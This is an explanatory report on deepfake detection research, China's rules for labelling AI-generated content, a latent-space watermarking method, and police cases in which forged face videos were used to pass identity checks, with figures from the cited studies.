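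Peng and colleagues also built a model, DA-CLIP, which learns to place a video close to the written descriptions of its flaws and then predicts the video's average rating from that position. The table gives the correlation between predicted and human ratings, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 means no linear relation.

| Model | New people | New swap entries | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA-CLIP | 0.842 | 0.872 | 0.856 |
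| OPDAI, a top-three method in 2023 | 0.832 | 0.835 | 0.738 |
| DeQA-Score, a general model retrained for the task | 0.756 | 0.777 | 0.598 |
| CLIP-IQA, a general model without retraining | 0.026 | −0.006 | 0.022 |

The descriptions help most when both the people and the entries are new. However, the 35 entries came from only about seven basic programs, so a new entry may be another team's version of a program in the training data. All the fakes date from 2022, and none has sound. Peng and colleagues point out that a model for predicting realism could also help forgers, who could use its predictions to train a generator to make more convincing fakes.

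### Forgeries from unseen generators

A detector trained on fakes from only one program can come to rely on that program's traces and accept fakes that lack them. Xuan, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Generalization of GAN Image Forensics*, measured this effect with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network mistakes for genuine ones. They trained a small detector on genuine faces and on fakes from one generator, PGGAN. It recognized 95.8% of new PGGAN fakes, but only 34.1% of those from WGAN-GP and 26.0% of those from DCGAN. It still recognized 95.1% of the genuine faces.

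Xuan and colleagues responded by blurring both real and fake training faces by random amounts, or adding random noise to them, so that the network could not rely on fine pixel patterns as easy clues. They did not alter the test images.

| Training images | PGGAN fakes detected | WGAN-GP fakes detected | DCGAN fakes detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 95.8% | 34.1% | 26.0% |
| Blurred | 95.5% | 43.1% | 35.0% |
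| With noise | 95.4% | 41.9% | 38.1% |

The method barely reduces the detector's performance on familiar fakes, but the detector still misses more than half of the unfamiliar ones. Some of the gap may also arise because Xuan and colleagues shrank the genuine and PGGAN faces from 1,024 to 128 pixels across, while the other two generators produced faces at 128 pixels directly.

In *Improving Generalization of Deepfake Detectors by Imposing Gradient Regularization*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2024) changed what the network minimizes in training rather than changing the pictures. In its general form, gradient regularization minimizes *L* + λ‖∇*L*‖, where *L* is the training error, ∇*L* measures how steeply the error changes when the network's weights or internal features shift slightly, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two detectors have an error of 0.10, one with a gradient of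 size 2 and the other with a gradient of size 0.5. With λ = 0.1, their totals are 0.30 and 0.15, so training favours the second. A detector that depends on the exact texture of one generator is likely to have a steep gradient, since a slight change in texture makes it less accurate. But the penalty only guards against small shifts, and a new kind of generator may leave quite different traces.

*Noise-Informed Diffusion-Generated Image Detection with Anomaly Attention* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) returned to the fine pixel noise that the 2019 method had tried to suppress. Diffusion models make a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The group ran a noise-removal program on 20,000 images from each of several sources and averaged the noise it removed. The averages for different diffusion models showed similar grid patterns, which were absent from photographs.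 If many generators share a trace, a detector trained on one can use it to recognize the others.

Their detector receives both the picture and its extracted noise. One branch of the network also gives extra weight to places that look like noise. For two points *i* and *j* in a feature map, the starting weight is

*A*<sub>*ij*</sub> = |*f*<sub>*i*</sub> − *f*<sub>*j*</sub>| / distance(*i*, *j*),

where *f* is the feature value at each point. A difference of 6 between neighbours at distance 1 gives a weight of 6, while the same difference at distance 3 gives only 2. A sharp change over a short distance is more likely to be noise, and one over a long distance may simply be a different object.

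The group trained the detector on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested it on images from six other generators, including BigGAN, a generative adversarial network.

| Generator | Ordinary network | Noise-informed detector |
|---|---|---|
| ADM | 55.6% | 74.3% |
| Glide | 69.8% | 98.0% |
| Midjourney | 54.1% | 85.3% |
| VQDM | 59.9% | 86.3% |
| Wukong | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| BigGAN | 67.8% | 93.0% |
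| Average | 67.8% | 89.2% |

The ordinary network is 99.9% accurate on Stable Diffusion itself, but little better than guessing on ADM and Midjourney. Most of the improvement comes from the noise rather than the new weighting. When Guan and colleagues gave the ordinary network only the extracted noise, its average accuracy rose from 67.8% to 81.2%. The detector is still weakest on ADM, at 74.3% accuracy. If it recognizes nearly all photographs and the test has equal numbers of real and generated images, it misses about half of the ADM images. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FIND*, have since reported an 11.7% improvement on the same image collection, GenImage, with a detector that runs 126 times faster than existing methods. They add noise to real photographs, which makes the photographs statistically similar to diffusion images but leaves them looking like the originals.

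CASIA researchers have also organized contests on faked speech. In ADD 2023, the second Audio Deepfake Detection Challenge, Jiangyan Yi, Jianhua Tao and colleagues set three kinds of task. One pitted makers of fake speech against detectors, as in the face contests. In another, teams had to find the altered stretches within a recording, the audio counterpart of localization. In the third, they had to identify which program had generated a recording. The test included a program absent from the training data, so a good system also had to recognize when a recording came from an unfamiliar program.

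### Detection in 2026

Two recent approaches try to avoid learning the traces of particular forgery programs. In one, *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks*, Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2026) retrain only 0.03% of the parameters of a large vision model already trained on general images. Changing so few parameters should preserve most of what the model learned from those images and limit how much it can memorize the quirks of the fakes it is trained on. They tested it on 14 datasets published between 2019 and 2025, while most earlier studies tested on only one or two datasets beyond their training data.

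A team led by the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Germany trained its detector only on genuine videos, according to *面部动作分析识别深度伪造准确率超95%* (Liu Xia, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the team's conference paper. The team uses FLAME, a mathematical model of the face that represents an expression with 53 numbers. The system learned how these numbers normally change while people talk from more than 450 hours of public video. It then compares the facial movements in a suspect video with those it predicts, and a large difference suggests a forgery.

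The average accuracy was above 95% on several established collections. The team also made a new test set with Sora 2, a video generator that OpenAI released in September 2025. Earlier detectors performed at about chance level on it, while the new system caught nearly 95% of the fakes. One likely reason is that Sora 2 generates the whole frame, so there is no seam around a pasted face. Unnatural movement can remain even when every frame looks right.

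The Sora 2 figure is the share of fakes caught. Liu does not report how many genuine videos the system flags, which also affects the figure's practical value. Liu also does not mention whether the test videos carried visible watermarks. *RobustSora* (2025) found that other video detectors partly rely on them. The system needs powerful hardware for training, requires a visible, moving face, and is not yet suitable for live video such as video calls. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) now carries a notice that the Sora product closed on 26 April 2026, so new fakes will increasingly come from other generators. The Sora 2 result is only indirect evidence of how well the system would detect those.

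## What China's synthetic media rules ask of detection

Detectors often miss the output of generators that were absent from their training data. Chinese law works around this mainly by requiring the companies that run generators to mark their output. Detectors still have to handle unmarked media, which include most of what a forger would want to pass off as real.

### The Deep Synthesis Provisions

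Deep synthesis is the Chinese legal term for producing text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes with generative algorithms. The Deep Synthesis Provisions came into force on 10 January 2023. They place duties on companies that offer such services, firms that supply the technology, users and app stores, according to Digital Policy Alert's English text, *Regulations on the Management of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services*.

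Article 6 forbids anyone to use these services to make or spread fake news or content that the law prohibits, such as content that endangers national security, damages the country's reputation or disrupts the economic and social order. Other articles require providers to verify each user's real identity, review what users enter and what the program produces, and report unlawful content to the authorities.

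Under Article 14, the provider of a tool that edits faces or voices should prompt the user to notify the person whose face or voice is being edited and to get that person's separate consent. The article doesn't require the provider to check that the user did so. Article 15 requires a security assessment of such tools.

Article 16 requires providers to add a technical mark to everything their users generate or edit. Article 17 requires a conspicuous label where the content could mislead the public, as with face swaps, imitated voices and chatbots. Article 18 forbids anyone to delete, alter or hide the mark or the label. The Provisions did not specify the form of the marks, so one company's software had no standard way to read another company's marks.

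### Visible labels and labels in the file

The Labeling Measures filled that gap on 1 September 2025. AGORA's translation, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), distinguishes explicit labels, which users can clearly perceive, from implicit labels, which are stored in the file data and are hard to notice. The Standardization Administration of China set the details in a mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025).

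The height of the lettering in a visible label must be at least 5% of the length of the picture's shortest side, or 54 pixels on a 1,080 by 1,920 picture. A video must show the label in its opening frames for at least two seconds. Audio carries either a spoken notice or the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI".

The implicit label is a line of text in the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with the content. It records the company that generated the item, the number that company assigned to it, and the platform that last distributed it. It also contains a value from 1 to 3, depending on how the platform learned that the item was AI-generated.

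| What the platform finds | Notice to viewers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| An implicit label in the metadata | The item is AI-generated | 1 |
| No such label, but the uploader declares AI use | The item may be AI-generated | 2 |
| Neither, but visible labels or other traces of generation | The item is suspected of being AI-generated | 3 |

An item that fits none of these rows gets no notice, which doesn't mean that it is genuine.

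Users may ask a provider for output without the visible label. The provider must then keep records for at least six months, and the implicit label stays in the file. Anyone who publishes such an item must declare it and add a visible label, as the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, explains in *关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知* (2025). According to the Oxford China Policy Lab's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), the image generator Dreamina charges extra for unmarked output.

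OCPL notes that a screenshot, a format conversion or an export from editing software can remove metadata. The standard reserves a field for a digital signature, which can reveal that someone has altered a label, but a file with no label has no signature to check. A watermark hidden in the picture would be harder to remove. The Measures encourage watermarks but don't require them, because the regulator considered them technically difficult or too expensive for many companies.

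### When the label is missing

Sources disagree on whether platforms must run a detector. OCPL reads the Measures as a duty to detect. Yu Yonghe, who heads a technical bureau at the Cyberspace Administration, wrote in February 2026 that the system contains no such duty (translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*). The wording fits Yu's account better, since the Measures require a notice once a platform has detected traces but set no standard for how thoroughly it must look. In practice, the regulator does push platforms to look. In March 2026 it told 12 large ones to test and improve their labelling tools (Yicai Global, 2026). OCPL found no binding standard for how accurate detection must be.

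A detector that looks accurate can still be wrong about most of the items it flags when fakes are rare. If users upload 10 million items and 1% of them are fake, a detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine items will flag 95,000 fakes and 495,000 genuine items. Only about 16% of its flags will be right. For half of them to be right, it could wrongly flag no more than about 1% of genuine items. If 30% of uploads were fake, 89% of the original detector's flags would be right.

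The volume in this example is realistic. According to OCPL, users post over 9 million times a day on Rednote, a Chinese social network, and upload over 130 million videos a day across the Chinese internet. OCPL also describes artists who draw on a livestream to prove their work is their own after platforms flag it as possibly AI-made. Labelling a work "suspected" does less harm than removing it, but it can still damage the artist's reputation. Commercial detectors that scored 91% on fully generated images scored only 55% on genuine images that AI had partly changed.

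### Enforcement and new rules in 2026

According to Yu, by early 2026 the main generation services had labelled more than 150 billion items, and the main distribution platforms had added notices to more than 220 million. The first figure includes text, much of which users probably never post, so the gap between the figures doesn't measure how many labels were lost between generation and distribution.

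Regulators also began to punish violations. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026) reported penalties against 13,421 accounts in February. In April regulators targeted companies, and TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) names the apps CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina. The measures included inquiries, warnings and orders to correct the problem, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). In early June, many clearly AI-generated videos on Rednote and WeChat still had no labels, according to OCPL.

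*中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an April 2026 overview by 解, 任 and 周 (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, still includes the Labeling Measures in the framework. It also describes a draft rule, published that month, on digital humans such as virtual presenters. The draft would require the words "digital human" to stay on screen throughout, whereas an ordinary video needs a label only at the start. Providers would also have to delete a digital human if the real person behind it withdrew consent.

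### A watermark that survives editing

Researchers at CASIA have developed a watermark that could serve as an implicit label for pictures made by latent diffusion models. These models first make a compressed version of a picture, the latent image, and then use a decoder to expand it into pixels. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the latent image has four channels of 64 × 64 numbers, and the finished picture is 512 × 512 pixels.

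Many earlier watermarks consist of small changes to pixels, which JPEG compression destroys unless they are strong enough to spoil the picture. *Latent Watermark* (Meng, Peng and Dong, 2024) instead writes and reads the message in the latent image, the compressed form that a decoder turns into the picture. One small network turns a message of, say, 48 bits into a 64 × 64 grid, and another merges the grid into the latent image's first channel before decoding. To read the message, the program compresses the picture back into a latent image, extracts the grid from the first channel and converts it to bits.

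Training these networks all at once from a random start did not work. Meng and colleagues therefore first trained the message networks on their own, and taught the merging network to leave the latent image unchanged. Only then did they train everything together to minimize

1.5 *L*<sub>z</sub> + *L*<sub>I</sub> + *L*<sub>M</sub>,

where *L*<sub>z</sub> is the change in the latent image, *L*<sub>I</sub> the visible change in the picture and *L*<sub>M</sub> the error in the recovered message. The diffusion model itself stayed fixed.

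They then tried ten ways of destroying the watermark. The table gives the share of marked pictures that the watermark reader still detected, at a threshold that fewer than 1% of unmarked pictures should pass.

| Method | Heavy JPEG compression | Heavy noise | Cropping | Regeneration by another diffusion model | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Watermark, 48 bits | 99.9% | 93.3% | 98.3% | 100% | 99.1% |
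| StegaStamp, 56 bits | 91.9% | 20.2% | 94.9% | 95.6% | 86.7% |
| RoSteALS, 56 bits | 94.7% | 85.2% | 72.1% | 41.2% | 85.5% |
| StableSignature, 48 bits | 28.0% | 0.0% | 99.0% | 0.4% | 33.2% |

A watermark also eases the problem of false flags, because one can calculate how often they should occur. An unmarked picture yields 48 essentially random bits, about half of which match the message by chance. With a threshold of 33 matches, about 0.7% of unmarked pictures pass as marked, or some 65,000 of the 9.9 million genuine items in the example above. Raising the threshold to 40 cuts that to about 16. At that threshold, most marked pictures would still pass after heavy JPEG compression, when the watermark reader recovers about 45 of the 48 bits, but most would fail after heavy noise, when it recovers only about 38. Meng and colleagues confirmed the 0.7% rate on generated pictures without a watermark,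 but photographs could behave differently.

Tracing the user is harder than recognizing the picture, because it requires every bit to be read correctly. If bit errors were independent, all 48 bits would survive heavy JPEG compression only about 3% of the time. Using some bits for error correction would help, but leave fewer for the message.

Rotating the picture by more than 10 degrees reduces the share of watermark bits read correctly to below 60%, when guessing gives 50%. A program can detect and undo such a rotation, however. A bigger limitation is that the method assumes the user reaches the generator through a company's service. Someone who runs an open model at home can leave the watermark out.

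### CASIA's documented part

No document shows that CASIA helped draft these rules. Four government departments issued the Labeling Measures. The foreword of GB 45438-2025 lists no individual drafters and names only the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Communist Party body, as proposing and overseeing the standard. Yu mentions unnamed experts in law, technology and standards, who may have included CASIA researchers. *给人工智能生成合成内容贴上数字标识* (邹, 2025), an official commentary on the rules, comes from a different institution, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies.

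The institute's links to state funding and industry are better documented. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences page on Bo Peng lists a national project on judging the quality of deep synthesis (2023 to 2026) and a local one on explainable deepfake detection (2023 to 2025). It also lists 19 patents, several on detecting forgeries. Only one is marked as transferred to a company. It covers a method for swapping and animating faces and went to Wenge (中科闻歌), though the page doesn't describe how Wenge uses it. There is no comparable record of a company adopting the group's detectors.

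### Forged faces at the login screen

In 2026, police in Jiaozhou, a city in Shandong province, broke up a group that used forged face videos to register accounts under other people's names. According to Xinhua's *揭秘"AI换脸"诈骗黑色产业链* (2026), they arrested 14 suspects and seized more than 50,000 generated videos. The group had sold over 80,000 accounts to buyers who used them to advertise gambling and pornography sites. The group bought stolen identity photos, animated them with foreign AI tools and used the videos in injection attacks on the platforms' face checks.

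In November, a Jiaozhou court convicted eight people in a similar case (*8人用AI伪造人脸识别视频获刑 AI伪造人脸注册交友账号20元起卖*, 荔枝新闻, 2026). It's unclear whether they belonged to the same group.

The labelling rules offer little protection here. The foreign tools may not add Chinese labels. Even a correct label in the metadata would be lost, because a face check receives a stream of pictures rather than the original file. A watermark in the pixels might survive, but it would help only if the generator had added one and the face check scanned for it.

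Some systems check much more than others. *能点头会眨眼却不是真人，谁在帮AI深度伪造"假人脸"通过验证？* (中国之声, 2026), a report by the state radio channel Voice of China, describes a Hangzhou case in which two people took over shopping accounts in the same way. A bank employee told the channel that bank systems may also examine image noise, lighting, texture and depth. A researcher at Fudan University recommended adding a second check that a forged face alone can't pass, such as a code sent to the phone.

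### Recordings as evidence

Proving a recording genuine is harder than proving it fake. One reliable trace of forgery is enough to prove it fake, but proving it genuine would require ruling out every method of forgery, including methods nobody has studied yet.

In 2019 experiments by Xuan and colleagues, a detector caught 26% of the fakes from an unfamiliar generator and wrongly flagged about 5% of genuine faces. Suppose a picture is equally likely to be genuine or to come from that generator. If the detector flags it, the probability that it is fake rises from 50% to 84%. If the detector does not flag it, the probability falls only to 44%. A court should therefore give little weight to a clean result unless it knows how well the detector handles current generators. An original file and a documented history of who held it may be better evidence.

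Labels do not remove this difficulty. A missing label does not prove that a recording is genuine, and someone trying to discredit a genuine recording could falsely declare it AI-generated when uploading it, although the Measures forbid forging labels. Police in Yangzhou took action against a man who had falsely called a company's driving video AI-generated, according to Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026).

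### Protection and censorship

Supporters present the rules as protection against deception. 邹 argues that labelling at the source limits abuse while interfering little with creative work. The consent rule gives people some say over how their faces are used, and regulators have penalized accounts that used face and voice swaps to impersonate public figures. In a survey that Yu cites, 60% of respondents said the labels helped them identify AI content, although the survey came from the secretariat of the committee that writes the rules' technical guides.

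The same provisions can serve censorship. Article 4 requires providers to follow the correct political direction, and a ban on damaging the country's reputation could cover satire as well as fraud. Providers must check identities, review what users type and report violations. The number in a file's metadata doesn't name the user, but a provider that has verified its users and kept its logs can probably look up who made the item, whether it is fraud or satire. In Meng and colleagues' scenario, the "regulator" who reads the watermark and traces the user may come from a government department.

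A country could adopt China's labelling rules without its content bans, because a label only describes how an item was made and doesn't require anyone to remove it. Chinese authorities enforce the two together. By early September 2026, a campaign against AI misuse had removed more than 5.61 million items, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The campaign's targets included impersonation, false information and vulgar content, but Xinhua gives no breakdown, so it's unclear how much of the removed material was fraudulent and how much was merely unwelcome to the authorities.
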